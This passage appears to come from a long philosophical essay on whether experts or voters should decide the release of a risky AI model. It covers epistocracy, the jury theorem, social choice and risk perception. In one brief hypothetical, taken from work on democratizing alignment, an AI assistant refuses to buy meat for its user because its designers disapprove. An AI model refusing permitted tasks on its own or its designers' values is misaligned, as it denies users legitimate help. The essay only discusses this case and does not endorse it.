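Landemore's argument would favour a panel on AI risk only if the question resembled building the ship. The relevant knowledge would have to be concentrated in people the appointing body could identify beforehand. The public's errors would have to run mostly in the same direction, perhaps because most people get their idea of AI from the same films and advertisements. She accepts that majority rule makes such errors worse, though she doubts they are common in a free society whose voters are minimally informed. The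 panel would also need to be diverse enough. If its nine members had all worked at the same few companies and trusted the same tests, they would be like the three experts who predicted 14, 15 and 16.

These conditions are most plausible for narrow technical questions, such as whether a safeguard can withstand a known attack. They are less plausible for forecasts of how millions of people will use or misuse a model, since teachers, nurses and police officers may each know things that computer scientists don't. It isn't clear that anyone could identify experts on where to set the threshold.

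### "What makes you boss?"

Even if a panel were more reliable, Estlund would deny that this alone gives it a right to decide. Estlund calls the assumption that expertise confers authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best how to treat a patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis, and Estlund doesn't think expertise can provide it.

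But people disagree about who the experts are. Estlund argues that even if the pope really did have access to God's will, it wouldn't follow that the state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because they can reasonably doubt the pope's authority. His general rule is that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A view can qualify without being true, but not every view qualifies. For example, the objections of someone who wants to dominate other races carry no moral weight.

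A government might appoint nine AI researchers to decide on the release in the invented case. One citizen might object that most of them used to work for AI companies and will be too lenient, and another that they have spent their careers warning about AI and will be too strict. Neither citizen is crazy or vicious. If both views are qualified, the panel can't claim authority over these citizens merely because it knows more, even if it does.

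Estlund still wants good decisions, and offers the jury trial as a model. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, so a jailer may not free a convict he thinks is innocent. The verdict would not have this authority if juries decided at random. Estlund thinks democratic laws are similarly binding because they come from a procedure that does better than chance and that qualified people can accept, even if one they could not accept would be more accurate. So a law that taxes someone unjustly can still be binding, within limits.

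Landemore avoids this objection because she thinks the group as a whole usually knows better than any set of experts within it, but that reply doesn't help someone who wants a panel to decide. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues instead that the objection doesn't block every argument for expert rule. Some doubts about experts may also be less reasonable than others. A resident who rejects the town engineer's calculations but can't find a mistake in them has a weak complaint, and so may a citizen who rejects a well-replicated test of an AI model.

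A defender of delegation can answer more simply that the panel's authority need not come from its expertise. If an elected legislature creates the panel, limits its powers and can abolish it, the panel's decisions bind citizens for the same reason that other laws do. The legislature creates the panel because its members know more, but the two sceptical citizens don't have to agree that they do, and can vote for candidates who promise to replace it. This answer becomes less convincing as the panel becomes more insulated from elected control. If nobody can overrule the panel or remove its members, the citizens can only be told that a past majority trusted these experts, and Estlund's question becomes hard to avoid.

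### How can voters tell who the experts are?

A legislature that appoints a panel has to recognise expertise it lacks. Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, think that theorists of democracy have neglected this problem. Their "fact of expertise" is that modern democracies depend on experts, without whom governments can hardly make rational decisions. Neither John Rawls nor Jürgen Habermas, two of the most influential political philosophers of the last century, treated this as a central fact that a theory of democracy must address. Estlund discusses expertise, but mainly to explain why those who know more shouldn't rule. Holst and Molander are more interested in how to make existing central banks, regulators and advisory committees reliable and accountable.

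They use clues from the philosopher Alvin Goldman to help a layperson choose between rival experts. The layperson can watch the experts argue, see whether other experts agree, look at their records and check for conflicts of interest. None of these is foolproof. A listener may not know enough to tell a good argument from a merely fluent one. Agreement among experts means little if they have copied each other, which is the jury theorem's independence problem again. A layperson may also be unable to assess a track record, and nobody has one for predicting AI accidents that kill a million people. Financial interests are relatively easy to discover, but it is harder to detect a bias that all the experts share.

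Holst and Molander conclude that laypeople usually end up trusting a whole community of experts to expose its own members' mistakes. Institutions can make this trust more reasonable by requiring experts to use scientific methods where these are available, base their conclusions on explicit arguments and publish the relevant background material, and by penalising sloppy work. Under such rules, the sceptical citizens in the invented case could at least have other specialists check the panel's calculations.

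Experts also make mistakes and tend to be overconfident. Holst and Molander cite psychological evidence of this but reject the conclusion that laypeople are just as likely to be right. In a later paper on Nordic advisory commissions, they list ten such worries and again propose to address them through the design of expert bodies. This is a reasonable response to expert fallibility, since voters are fallible too. It is less reassuring if the available experts all share a blind spot, because publishing their reasoning helps only if someone outside the group can criticise it.

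They also argue that experts have a distinct role even though policy mixes facts and values. To regulate a toxin, somebody has to decide which effects count as bad and whether it matters who suffers them. Measuring those effects is then largely a technical task. Estimating AI risk can be separated in the same way from deciding how much of it to accept.

### The argument from existential risk

Some philosophers think the stakes are high enough to question equal votes. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons start from Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of a just society without knowing what place they will have in it or which generation they belong to. Rawls argued that these people would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote per person. Porter and Gibbons reply that they would also be very anxious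 to avoid existential catastrophes, such as human extinction or an inescapable worldwide tyranny. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total risk of such a catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6. If democracy might be worse than some other system at reducing that risk, the people in the original position have a reason not to require it.

Porter and Gibbons give three reasons for doubting democracy. Voters are often ignorant, because learning about politics takes a lot of effort and a single vote almost never changes the result. Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, is one of their examples of a risk that is hard to understand without technical knowledge. Voters also have little incentive to reason well about what they do know, and may even lose friends by moderating their opinions. Finally, politicians who want to be re-elected favour policies with quick, visible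 benefits and leave the costs to people who can't yet vote.

An epistemic democrat might answer that voters don't need to understand AI if they can follow a party, newspaper or organisation that does. Porter and Gibbons object that parties pander to voters' mistakes, and that people often choose sources for being entertaining or agreeable. They also doubt that most voters do better than chance on existential risk. If voters don't, the jury theorem works against democracy. How badly voters misjudge risk is disputed. Estlund warns against inferring too much from ignorance, since parents do badly in surveys about children's health and education but may still make good decisions for their own children.

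Another reply is that democracies have done better than other states. Hannon notes that they tend to avoid famines and mass murder of their own citizens, and are generally more peaceful and prosperous. Porter and Gibbons accept that today's democracies outperform today's autocracies, but suggest that liberal institutions may deserve more of the credit than elections do. They are interested in untried systems that would keep freedom of conscience and other basic liberties but distribute political power unequally. They compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. A gambler who has not seen the other horses can't be sure it will lose, but has reason to doubt that it is the best bet.

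A gambler who sees that one horse is injured still doesn't know which of the others to back. Similarly, Porter and Gibbons say they don't know which system would minimise existential risk, or even that democracy would not. They also don't claim that existential risk outweighs every other consideration, such as the importance of an equal vote for people's self-respect. They conclude that justice should permit "political experimentalism", in which societies try different systems, including some undemocratic ones, and compare the results. Expert rule is one candidate, and a legislature chosen by lottery is another.

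The argument fits frontier AI imperfectly. An accident that kills a million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, and Porter and Gibbons mention that people dispute whether misaligned AI is an existential risk. Their complaint about short-termism is strongest for dangers thousands of years away, such as an asteroid impact. If an AI disaster could happen before the next election, politicians would have a selfish reason to prevent it. They might still neglect it because it is unlikely, but so might experts, since Porter and Gibbons accept that the psychological causes of short-term thinking affect people under any political system.

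They also consider reforms that would make democracy more far-sighted, such as an ombudsman for future generations or a randomly selected chamber. They doubt these would be enough, because voters who care more about the future may still be wrong about how to protect it. Oddly, they say little about a more ordinary reform, in which elected legislators hand technical decisions to a regulator. Such a regulator would deal with voters' ignorance more directly than an ombudsman would, and every citizen would keep an equal vote.

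A legislature could treat such a regulator as an experiment and let its powers expire after five years unless renewed. But five years without the accident would barely help legislators tell whether the regulator had reduced the risk a hundredfold or not at all. The chance of avoiding the accident for five years would be 99.5% if the annual risk were 1 in 1,000, and 99.995% if it were 1 in 100,000. Legislators would have to judge the regulator by its reasoning, its handling of smaller incidents and the accuracy of its predictions about more common events.

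## Why should voters' choices count even when voters may be wrong?

Horn thinks the epistemic case for experts is wrong to treat a vote on the release as an attempt to find the right answer. Voters usually choose the candidate or policy they prefer, unlike jurors, who decide questions of fact such as whether the defendant committed the crime. Someone who is bad at predicting accidents may still know what they prefer.

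### What does an election ask?

Horn imagines a ballot that asks which candidate is most likely to produce the greatest total well-being in the constituency over the next four years. He expects many voters to ignore the question and vote for whoever they want to win. Some may want to help or hurt a particular group, and a few may hope the winner governs badly because that would damage a party's prospects. An epistemic democrat must treat these votes as poor evidence of which candidate would most increase well-being. Horn considers them as good as any others because they accurately record what the voters want.

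Horn therefore separates two senses in which an election result can be correct. In the first, Correctness (A), the majority's support is reliable evidence that a policy is better by some outside standard. In the second, Correctness (B), the procedure is fair and the count is accurate, as his strict version of choice democracy requires. Suppose 60% vote against the release in the invented case, but officials accidentally swap the totals, so the model is released. It cures several diseases and harms nobody. The outcome is better, but the voters didn't choose it. Horn thinks only (B) describes self-government.

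Even a sound jury theorem wouldn't change Horn's mind, because it would show that votes are good evidence about a question the voters weren't asked. He argues that if we care about what people want, using their votes to estimate something else is an odd and inefficient way to show it.

If voters turned out to be right less than half the time, an epistemic democrat who valued majority rule only for finding the truth would have no reason to keep it. Horn thinks such a person should then hand power to wise guardians or, as John Stuart Mill recommended, give extra votes to the better educated. He also doubts that a loss of accuracy could explain the dread and grief people feel when their democracy is collapsing, even if they have no obvious personal stake in it.

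This argument is strong against anyone who values voting only as a means to good decisions, but few epistemic democrats hold that view. Estlund, for example, could still defend equal votes on the ground that people can reasonably reject anyone's claim to know better. The grief might also have other causes, such as fear of what the new rulers will do to other people.

Horn's theory also doesn't easily explain a common kind of regret. A voter who supports the release because she wants cheaper medicine, and then learns that the model can't help with medicine, will probably say she voted the wrong way. Horn can say that her vote correctly recorded what she wanted at the time and that she may vote differently next time, but she wanted the medicine more than the release.

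Landemore objects that if votes only record preferences, it is hard to see why politicians argue, or why a government would mail its citizens a 300-page constitution before a referendum. Horn replies that reasons can change what people want. A pamphlet setting out the accident estimates and the $50 billion of benefits would help even a voter who only wanted to work out her own preference.

### Do votes add up to a single choice?

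If democracy means doing what the people want, there has to be something they want. Suppose three voters rank three policies for the new model.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Release it now | Delay it for a year | Ban it |
| **Ben** | Delay it for a year | Ban it | Release it now |
| **Cara** | Ban it | Release it now | Delay it for a year |

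Cara ranks delay last because she thinks it would lose much of the benefit without removing the danger. Ana and Cara prefer release to delay, Ana and Ben prefer delay to a ban, and Ben and Cara prefer a ban to release. Every policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the group votes on release against delay first, release wins and then loses to a ban. If it votes on delay against a ban first, delay wins and then loses to release. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three policies chosen by leaving it out of the first vote.

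The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond this way of voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two; and no single person's ranking always determines the group's.

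The political scientist William Riker concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that voting can't reveal a popular will, so elections are useful only for removing bad officials. Mackie's *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009) lists Riker's reasons, including that voters can misstate their preferences to gain an advantage and that different voting rules can pick different winners.

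*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives a small example of the last problem. Four voters rank option a first, b second and c third. Two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. Option a is the first choice of four of the seven voters, so it wins if only first choices count. But if each first place earns two points and each second place one, b wins nine points to eight.

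Horn replies that he needs only a sensible rule for the decision at hand, one that counts everybody's choice equally and gives a coherent answer, rather than a definition of the general will that fits every situation. He draws on the mathematician Kenneth May, whose best-known theorem shows that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, always gives a result (which may be a tie) and lets one changed vote break a tie. Majority preferences also can't form a cycle when there are only two options.

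For longer lists of options, Horn favours approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable and the one with the most marks wins. This avoids Arrow's result because it doesn't use rankings. If Ana accepts release or delay, Ben accepts only delay and Cara accepts only a ban, delay wins with two marks. But if Ana accepts only release and the others vote as before, all three policies tie with one mark each, even though nobody's ranking has changed.

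Horn accepts that another fair rule might have produced a different winner. He gives the example of eight friends choosing a soda for a party, where several methods would each give a democratic answer. This is harder to accept when the choice is about an AI model that might kill a million people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, important results suggest that no single method is best in all situations, so someone has to choose one.

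May's theorem doesn't remove that difficulty. Mackie points out that democratic decisions nearly always involve more than two options, even when the ballot shows only two. A yes-or-no referendum on the release leaves out the option of delaying it for a year, and whoever wrote the question excluded that option for everyone.

Evidence about real voters is a stronger reply to Riker. Mackie reports that cycles are absent or trivial in the measured preferences of large electorates. Cycles once looked common because theorists assumed that every ranking was equally likely, the assumption that makes them most frequent. But voters live in the same world and want many of the same things, so their rankings overlap.

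A vote on the acceptable-risk threshold may be especially safe from cycles, because the options run from strictest to loosest along a single line. Suppose five voters would set the limit on annual risk at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and each likes a limit less the further it is from their own on either side. The middle voter's limit, 1 in 10,000, then beats every other limit by at least three votes to two. Riker's challenge is stronger when voters must choose a whole package, such as a threshold plus rules on liability and on who shares the profits.

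### Equal authority

Someone can reject Horn's theory of voting and still object to rule by experts. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people disagree about justice and the common good, and that everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour the interests they know best. If a few people have more say, their biases will shape the law, and everyone else has reason to suspect that their interests count for less. Giving each person an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all see.

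Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, is more concerned with hierarchy. On his view, people have a complaint when others hold power over them and they lack an equal opportunity to influence it, even if those in power are kind and wise. A panel of nine experts could set an excellent risk threshold and still leave ten million citizens as subordinates.

Neither argument requires voters to be good at estimating risk, so evidence that voters are ignorant doesn't refute either one. But both are stronger objections to insulated experts than to a panel that an elected legislature can overrule or dismiss, because the panel's members do a special job without ranking above other citizens.

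### Blind deference

Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, objects to institutions that expect citizens to defer blindly. She distinguishes three senses in which deference can be blind. Citizens may know nothing about the issue, have no reason to trust a particular decision-maker, or have no reason to expect the decision to match their own interests, values and aims. Lafont calls the third politically blind deference and thinks it is incompatible with self-government. Someone who picks a representative by tossing a coin defers in this way, because for all she knows the representative will vote against everything she cares about.

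A citizen who knows nothing about computer science can let a panel estimate the chance of an accident without deferring blindly in Lafont's sense, if she has reason to think she would reach the same estimate with the same information. But the panel's skill at forecasting gives her no reason to expect its members to agree with her about how much risk to accept. She may think, for example, that no commercial benefit could justify a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths.

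*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* argues that deference to technical experts isn't blind, because people can give the experts' greater knowledge as a reason for it. Lafont's distinction shows the limit of this reply. Superior knowledge is a reason to trust the panel, but not a reason to expect its members to share one's values, which they may not even know. *The expertocratic shortcut* says that scientific experts are often ignorant of citizens' perspectives in politically charged research.

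Linares (2023) argues in *Democracia sin atajos* that Lafont's ideal requires too much thinking from ordinary citizens and overlooks the benefits of deferring to people who know more. The criticism seems fair when applied to Lafont's account of what it takes to make a decision one's own. A citizen who accepts a ruling on editing the genes of human embryos, for example, must work out why it is right and which of her other beliefs have to change. Few people could do this for every regulation. But Lafont's minimum requirement is much easier to meet, since a voter can rely on a party or organisation that she has some reason to think shares her aims.

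Lafont's objection also applies to Horn's referendum. Someone who accepts a decision simply because the majority made it has no more reason to expect to agree with it than someone who accepts whatever a panel decides. The political theorist Robert Goodin replies that, under certain conditions, majority rule lets each person get their way as often as possible. Lafont grants that a citizen who relied on this wouldn't be deferring blindly, but she adds that people care less about how often they win than about what is at stake when they lose. For example, someone who lost a vote on a risk of a million deaths would take little comfort in having won nine votes on parking.

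### The same dispute in AI alignment

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act on the right values, has its own version of this argument. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare "epistocratic" approaches, in which moral theories or experts determine a system's values, with democratic ones, in which the people affected do. Developers can train a model on human judgements or written principles, but experts or the public could supply either, so the training method doesn't settle who determines the values.

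One argument for the democratic approach is that the public would choose better values. Steingrüber and Baum reply that experts could also vote among themselves and invoke the jury theorem. They add that the theorem assumes a correct answer exists, whereas many people favour a democratic approach partly because they are unsure whether moral questions have one.

The other argument is that experts would impose their values on people who reject them. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove. Steingrüber and Baum think this coerces the user only if she has no practical alternative, such as another assistant or a trip to the shop. If several assistants with different values are available, experts could choose each one's values without coercing anybody.

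Competition does not let people avoid catastrophic risk in the same way. A person who objects to the model in the invented case can refuse to use it and still die in the accident. The argument for a public decision is therefore stronger for the model's release than for an assistant's shopping policy.

Steingrüber and Baum also warn that a democratic process needs rules before it can begin, and that some people may reasonably reject those rules. Even if everyone accepts the rules, they may share too few values to guide an AI system. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that each approach may be insufficient alone, and suggest combining expert judgement with public input and safeguards against AI monopolies.

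AI can also help work out what the public thinks by summarising thousands of written opinions or predicting which statements people would support. Revel and Pénigaud see value in such tools but oppose using them to make binding decisions. They argue that a people's collective will is indeterminate, so any summary is only one of several reasonable pictures of it. They think it should guide citizens but leave the decision to them. Horn would presumably object for a different reason, that predicting how people would vote is not the same as letting them vote.

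### What could voters decide about the release?

In *Democracy Naturalised*, a 2021 interview, Horn told Marshall that his theory is compatible with respecting scientific expertise about facts, but that science can't settle questions of value. In the invented case, experts would estimate the risk and voters would decide whether to accept it.

He applies this division even to survival. In the preface to *Democratic Theory Naturalized*, he asks how democratic theory can stay neutral on matters such as preventing nuclear war and keeping the environment fit for children. He answers that when such questions depend on values, his own opinion has no special standing and the first task is to find out what people want. Others divide the questions differently. Ronald Dworkin thought only "choice-sensitive" issues depend on what people prefer, and Elizabeth Anderson would let citizens choose the goals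 but not necessarily the means.

The division is hard to maintain when voters ignore the experts. Suppose 60% approve the release, but half of them do so because they believe there is no chance of an accident. Horn told Marshall that false information doesn't make a vote worth less. He can call the vote a poor choice if it will leave people less able to get what they choose in future, but he won't let an expert overrule it.

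Mackie takes a similar position without sharing the rest of Horn's theory. If all voters were mistaken about a fact, he would want evidence and argument to change their minds rather than a voting rule that reversed their judgement, because he respects the judgement of free and equal people.

This is a good reason not to cancel the vote, but it doesn't justify acting on the result immediately. Horn recommends repeat votes rather than supermajorities on crucial matters. A government could hold a first vote, publish a survey showing what supporters believed about the risk, give experts time to respond and hold a second vote before the release. The public would still decide, and anyone who had voted for the release believing the model was risk-free could reconsider.

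### What if voters choose to delegate?

Voters may not want to make the decision themselves. If 70% would rather leave the threshold to a panel, a choice democrat who insists on a referendum ignores their choice. Horn has no general objection to letting others decide. He wants elected representatives to act as trustees, who use their own judgement, provided voters can recall them. He would also let voters reverse laws and certain kinds of judicial decision.

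Giving power to an AI panel fits this view only if voters can take that power back. The panel then decides because the public still wants it to, or at least hasn't taken the trouble to stop it. If 70% vote to give the panel permanent control and ten years later 80% want to end it, keeping the panel would follow the old choice and ignore the new one. It would also bind some people who were too young to vote the first time.

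People sometimes want protection from their own later choices, as when a drinker gives a friend his car keys and asks her not to return them that night. A public that fears being swept along by excitement about a new model could want the same protection, and a defender of permanent delegation might use this analogy to support it. But permanent delegation binds other people indefinitely, whereas the drinker binds only himself until morning. Requiring two votes six months apart to abolish the panel would guard against a passing mood and still let a settled majority abolish it.

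Lafont thinks being able to revoke a panel's authority isn't enough. If citizens authorised a dictator to make every political decision, their right to change their minds later wouldn't make the country a democracy in the meantime. A panel told to do whatever it thinks best gives citizens very little reason to expect results they could endorse, however easily they can abolish it. The best answer is to limit what the panel may decide. If it applies a public threshold of 1 in 10,000, explains its decisions and answers to an elected legislature, citizens have some reason to expect results they could endorse.

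Voters must also be able to abolish the panel in practice. If abolishing it requires a treaty change that a dozen governments must approve, a legal right to abolish it may be almost useless to the voters of one country.

### People who bear the risk without a vote

Suppose 900,000 of the million people who would die in the accident live abroad. A national referendum might show that the country's voters accept the risk to themselves, but not that anyone else does. Horn gives the vote to the people who live in a territory because its laws apply to them, so the 900,000 people abroad would have no vote on the release.

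Lafont suggests separating two principles. Democracy requires that everyone subject to a rule have a say in it, while justice requires fair rules for our dealings with everyone we can't avoid affecting. Foreigners might then have no claim to vote in another country's election but a strong claim to protection from the risks that country creates for them. A choice democrat can accept this and support an international agreement that limits what each country's voters may approve. Delegating the decision to national experts wouldn't solve the problem by itself, since foreigners don't appoint them either. But the experts' mandate could require them to count a death abroad the same as a death at home, whereas a referendum can't require voters to reason that way.

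Children are less of a problem if the decision can be changed later, because they will eventually be able to vote on it. Horn would lower the voting age to about sixteen, which helps teenagers but not younger children. Future people can't vote, but Horn's theory does give them some weight, since he told Marshall that expert judgements must never make the desires of potential future choosers irrelevant. Under the theory, a choice is also better for a group if it is likely to lead to more successful choices later. A release that might kill a million people does badly on that measure unless its benefits enable more such choices than the deaths would prevent.

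But nobody votes on behalf of the people who will make those later choices. A legislature could appoint a guardian for children and future people, with the power to demand a second vote. The guardian would have to guess what they want, as parents often do, and the public would still make the final decision. This seems a modest concession for a choice democrat, since these people's choices would otherwise count for nothing.

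### Choices that nobody can take back

Repeat votes, recall and revocable grants work only if people survive to use them. After the accident in the invented case, most electorates could still change their policy, though this would not help those who had died. After an existential catastrophe, no later vote could correct the one that allowed it.

Horn is willing to follow majorities even in extreme cases, such as the plan of Thanos, a villain in the Avengers films, to kill half of everyone in the universe. Suppose a majority voted fairly for this because everyone would otherwise probably die within ten years. Horn says that a genuine populist might hide under the bed after hearing the result, but wouldn't call it despotism to carry out the plan. His example is easier than the AI case in one respect, because Thanos chooses his victims at random and the plan's supporters and opponents therefore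 face the same danger.

Mackie describes a harder case, in which a herding people unanimously comes to believe that slaughtering all its cattle will bring paradise on earth. He asks whether we wouldn't want a rule to filter out false beliefs that would lead to a group's extinction. Everyone agrees, so there is no minority to protect, but the herders' chance to discover their mistake still needs protection.

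A choice democrat can defend such protection without claiming to know what is good for people. Horn holds that a majority may not introduce slavery or restrict political speech, because democracy couldn't work properly if it did. By the same reasoning, a majority may not destroy the electorate's ability to choose again, which would rule out a policy certain to cause human extinction even if everyone voted for it.

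The reasoning is much less clear for a policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. Banning everything with any chance of ending democracy would ban nearly everything, including some research that might prevent a different catastrophe, so someone would have to set a limit on the chance allowed. If voters can change that limit, it protects their future choices only as long as they want it to. If they can't, an earlier majority or an unelected body has decided how much risk to their own survival voters may accept.

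## Do voters misjudge risk, or do they value it differently?

Suppose 60% of voters want to block the release in the invented case. They may think the accident is far more likely than any expert does, in which case a government that overruled them would be correcting a mistake. Or they may accept the experts' figures and still think that $50 billion a year isn't worth even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths, and overruling them would replace their values with someone else's. The vote count is the same either way, but the case for leaving the decision to experts depends partly on why voters and experts disagree.

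### Values and blunders

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks ordinary people often get the odds wrong. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he wrote that democratic governments should "respond to people's values, not to their blunders". He would give politically insulated experts the power to regulate risks using cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on a policy's good and bad effects and compares the totals.

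Sunstein blames many of the blunders on heuristics, mental shortcuts that answer hard questions quickly and usually work well enough. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. People tend to overestimate deaths from tornadoes and murder, which make the news, and underestimate deaths from diabetes and heart disease. This shortcut could mislead people about AI in either direction. Someone who has watched many films about murderous robots may think a disaster is likely because it is easy to imagine. Someone else may conclude that no AI accident will ever kill a million people because none has so far.

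Another shortcut is the affect heuristic, in which a person's feelings about a technology shape their view of both its risks and its benefits. People who like a technology tend to think it is useful and safe, and people who dislike it tend to think the opposite. But a very useful technology can also be very dangerous. In experiments, telling people only that an unfamiliar technology was risky also lowered their opinion of its benefits. An advertisement about AI curing cancer might make viewers less afraid of an AI accident, even though it told them nothing about accidents.

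If mental shortcuts cause most of the disagreement between voters and experts, people who think harder should move closer to the experts. Sunstein could then argue that a government that ignores voters' fears is following the judgement voters would reach if they had more time to think.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, think this misses the main reason people disagree about risk. They emphasise cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's idea of a good society. Research on cultural cognition often places people on two scales, one from hierarchy (a preference for clear ranks and authority) to egalitarianism, and the other from individualism to communitarianism (a preference for solving problems collectively). A hierarchical individualist may hear a proposal to regulate AI companies as an insult to business leaders and the free market,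 and so play down the danger. An egalitarian who blames large companies for inequality may readily believe in the same danger.

On this view, experts who dismiss a public fear as irrational may be overriding the public's values as well as correcting an error. Kahan and colleagues argue that expert cost-benefit analysis "systematically detaches law from popular understandings of the ideal society". They add, perhaps mischievously, that this detachment might be the best defence of Sunstein's proposal, because it would stop rival cultural groups from using the law to endorse their own way of life. They also think cultural cognition helps explain why experts disagree. If so, appointing experts would not remove cultural conflict from the decision.

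### The skin cream and the gun ban

If Sunstein is right, people who are good with numbers should be less biased about politically sensitive risks. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 1,111 American adults in spring 2013. The researchers measured each person's political outlook and numeracy (the ability and inclination to reason with numbers), then gave each person one of four versions of the same problem.

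Two versions described a trial of a new skin cream, with a small table showing how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without it. The other two used the same figures for the number of cities where crime went down or up, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings so that the correct answer was that the cream or ban had worked in one version of each pair and had backfired in the other.

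The figures were a trap. This table uses rounder numbers than the experiment did, but works in the same way.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 200 | 100 |
| **Did not use the cream** | 80 | 20 |

Only 67% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 80% of those who didn't use it. People may mistakenly conclude that the cream works because 200 is more than 100 and also more than 80.

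Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. In the skin-cream versions, more numerate people did better, with 75% of roughly the most numerate tenth answering correctly, and political outlook made no meaningful difference. In the gun versions, only 57% of that top tenth were right. Liberal Democrats did better when the figures showed that the ban had reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the figures showed that it had increased crime.

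Surprisingly, the most numerate people were the most divided. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues suggest that people stop at the first answer they see if they like it and look harder if they don't, and that numerate people who look harder are better at finding the mistake.

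Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, report that later studies have found the political bias again but have mostly failed to replicate the second result, that the bias grows with numeracy. Gustafsson and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. In their first experiment, 974 British residents saw figures about either a skin cream or the effect of Muslim prayer rooms on support for extremism in German towns. Explaining how to do the calculation helped only slightly. In a second experiment, the bias fell substantially when the researchers added percentages to the table.

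So people may be more willing to accept an unwelcome fact if they can see it without doing arithmetic. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants voters to decide about AI. A government can print safety test results as percentages, but it can't do that with the true probability of an accident that has never happened.

Kahan and colleagues also stress that few factual questions become symbols of group loyalty. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work or whether mobile phones are a health risk. On such questions, people who understand science better generally agree more with the evidence, as Sunstein would expect. His theory may therefore fit most risks, while cultural cognition may explain the smaller number that cause a disproportionate share of political fights.

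Both theories give reasons to doubt the jury theorem's assumption that voters' errors are independent. If people share their party's mistakes, the two parties' errors may partly cancel out, but the result will depend more on which party is larger than on the evidence.

### What would informed voters want?

Sunstein's distinction between values and blunders suggests that governments should ideally follow the preferences people would have if they knew the facts. This would respect what voters care about without acting on their mistakes, but it is hard to do because nobody can observe those preferences.

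Suppose Dana and Eli both vote to block the release. Dana believes the accident has a 1 in 100 chance each year, and would accept any risk below 1 in 2,000. Eli believes the chance is 1 in 100,000, but would accept only a risk below 1 in a million. If both learned that the true figure was 1 in 10,000, Dana would change her mind and Eli would not, but a government that sees only their ballots can't know this.

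It could ask them, but people may not know how they would feel about facts they don't yet believe. A more basic problem in the invented case is that the experts disagree. An informed Dana would support the release at their lowest estimate, 1 in 100,000, and oppose it at their highest, 1 in 1,000. Knowing everything about Dana's values wouldn't reveal which estimate to use.

This leaves the government with a responsiveness dilemma. It will sometimes act on false beliefs such as Dana's if it follows the votes as cast, but it may also ignore values such as Eli's if it follows the experts instead.

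Cost-benefit analysis is appealing because it takes the probabilities from experts and the values from the public. To estimate how much people would pay to avoid a small risk, analysts ask them or look at the extra pay they get for dangerous work. But a roofer who accepts higher wages for a slightly greater chance of falling has agreed to a risk to himself. His wages are weak evidence of what price to put on exposing a million other people to a risk they never agreed to.

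Surveys avoid that leap but have other problems. When people put a price on a risk, they can use the same shortcuts that distort their estimates of its probability. Some people object to pricing lives or public goods at all, and protest by answering zero, naming an absurdly large sum or refusing to answer. Analysts usually exclude these responses, so if Eli gave one, his objection wouldn't be counted, even though he had his facts right.

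Cultural cognition adds a further difficulty, because Dana's worldview may have shaped both her values and her belief about the accident. If so, learning the correct probability might change her values too. An analyst who combined that probability with her present values could arrive at a preference she wouldn't hold either before or after learning it.

Kahan and colleagues came close to suggesting that we give up on the ideal and follow people's actual preferences. They reasoned that people whose fears express their values would probably want the same policy even after discovering their mistake. But the experiment with percentages showed that evidence can sometimes change people's minds about a politically charged question. Kahan and Slovic later accepted that they had overstated their position if they seemed to want democracies to respect every culturally grounded fear, however mistaken.

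Some people's preferences wouldn't change. A voter might say a model is too dangerous but oppose a perfectly safe one just as strongly, because it would make billionaires richer. Horn would count her vote like any other. But a panel that correctly tells her the model is safe hasn't overridden her values, because her real complaint is about money, which a tax would address better than a strict limit on accidents.

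*The 'Better Argument' in Legitimate Risk Governance*, which is mainly about natural disasters, recommends public deliberation rather than handing risk decisions to experts. Deliberation would let people learn the facts and then say what they want, but a government still wouldn't know what people who didn't take part would have concluded.

### What do Americans think about AI risk?

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September following warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

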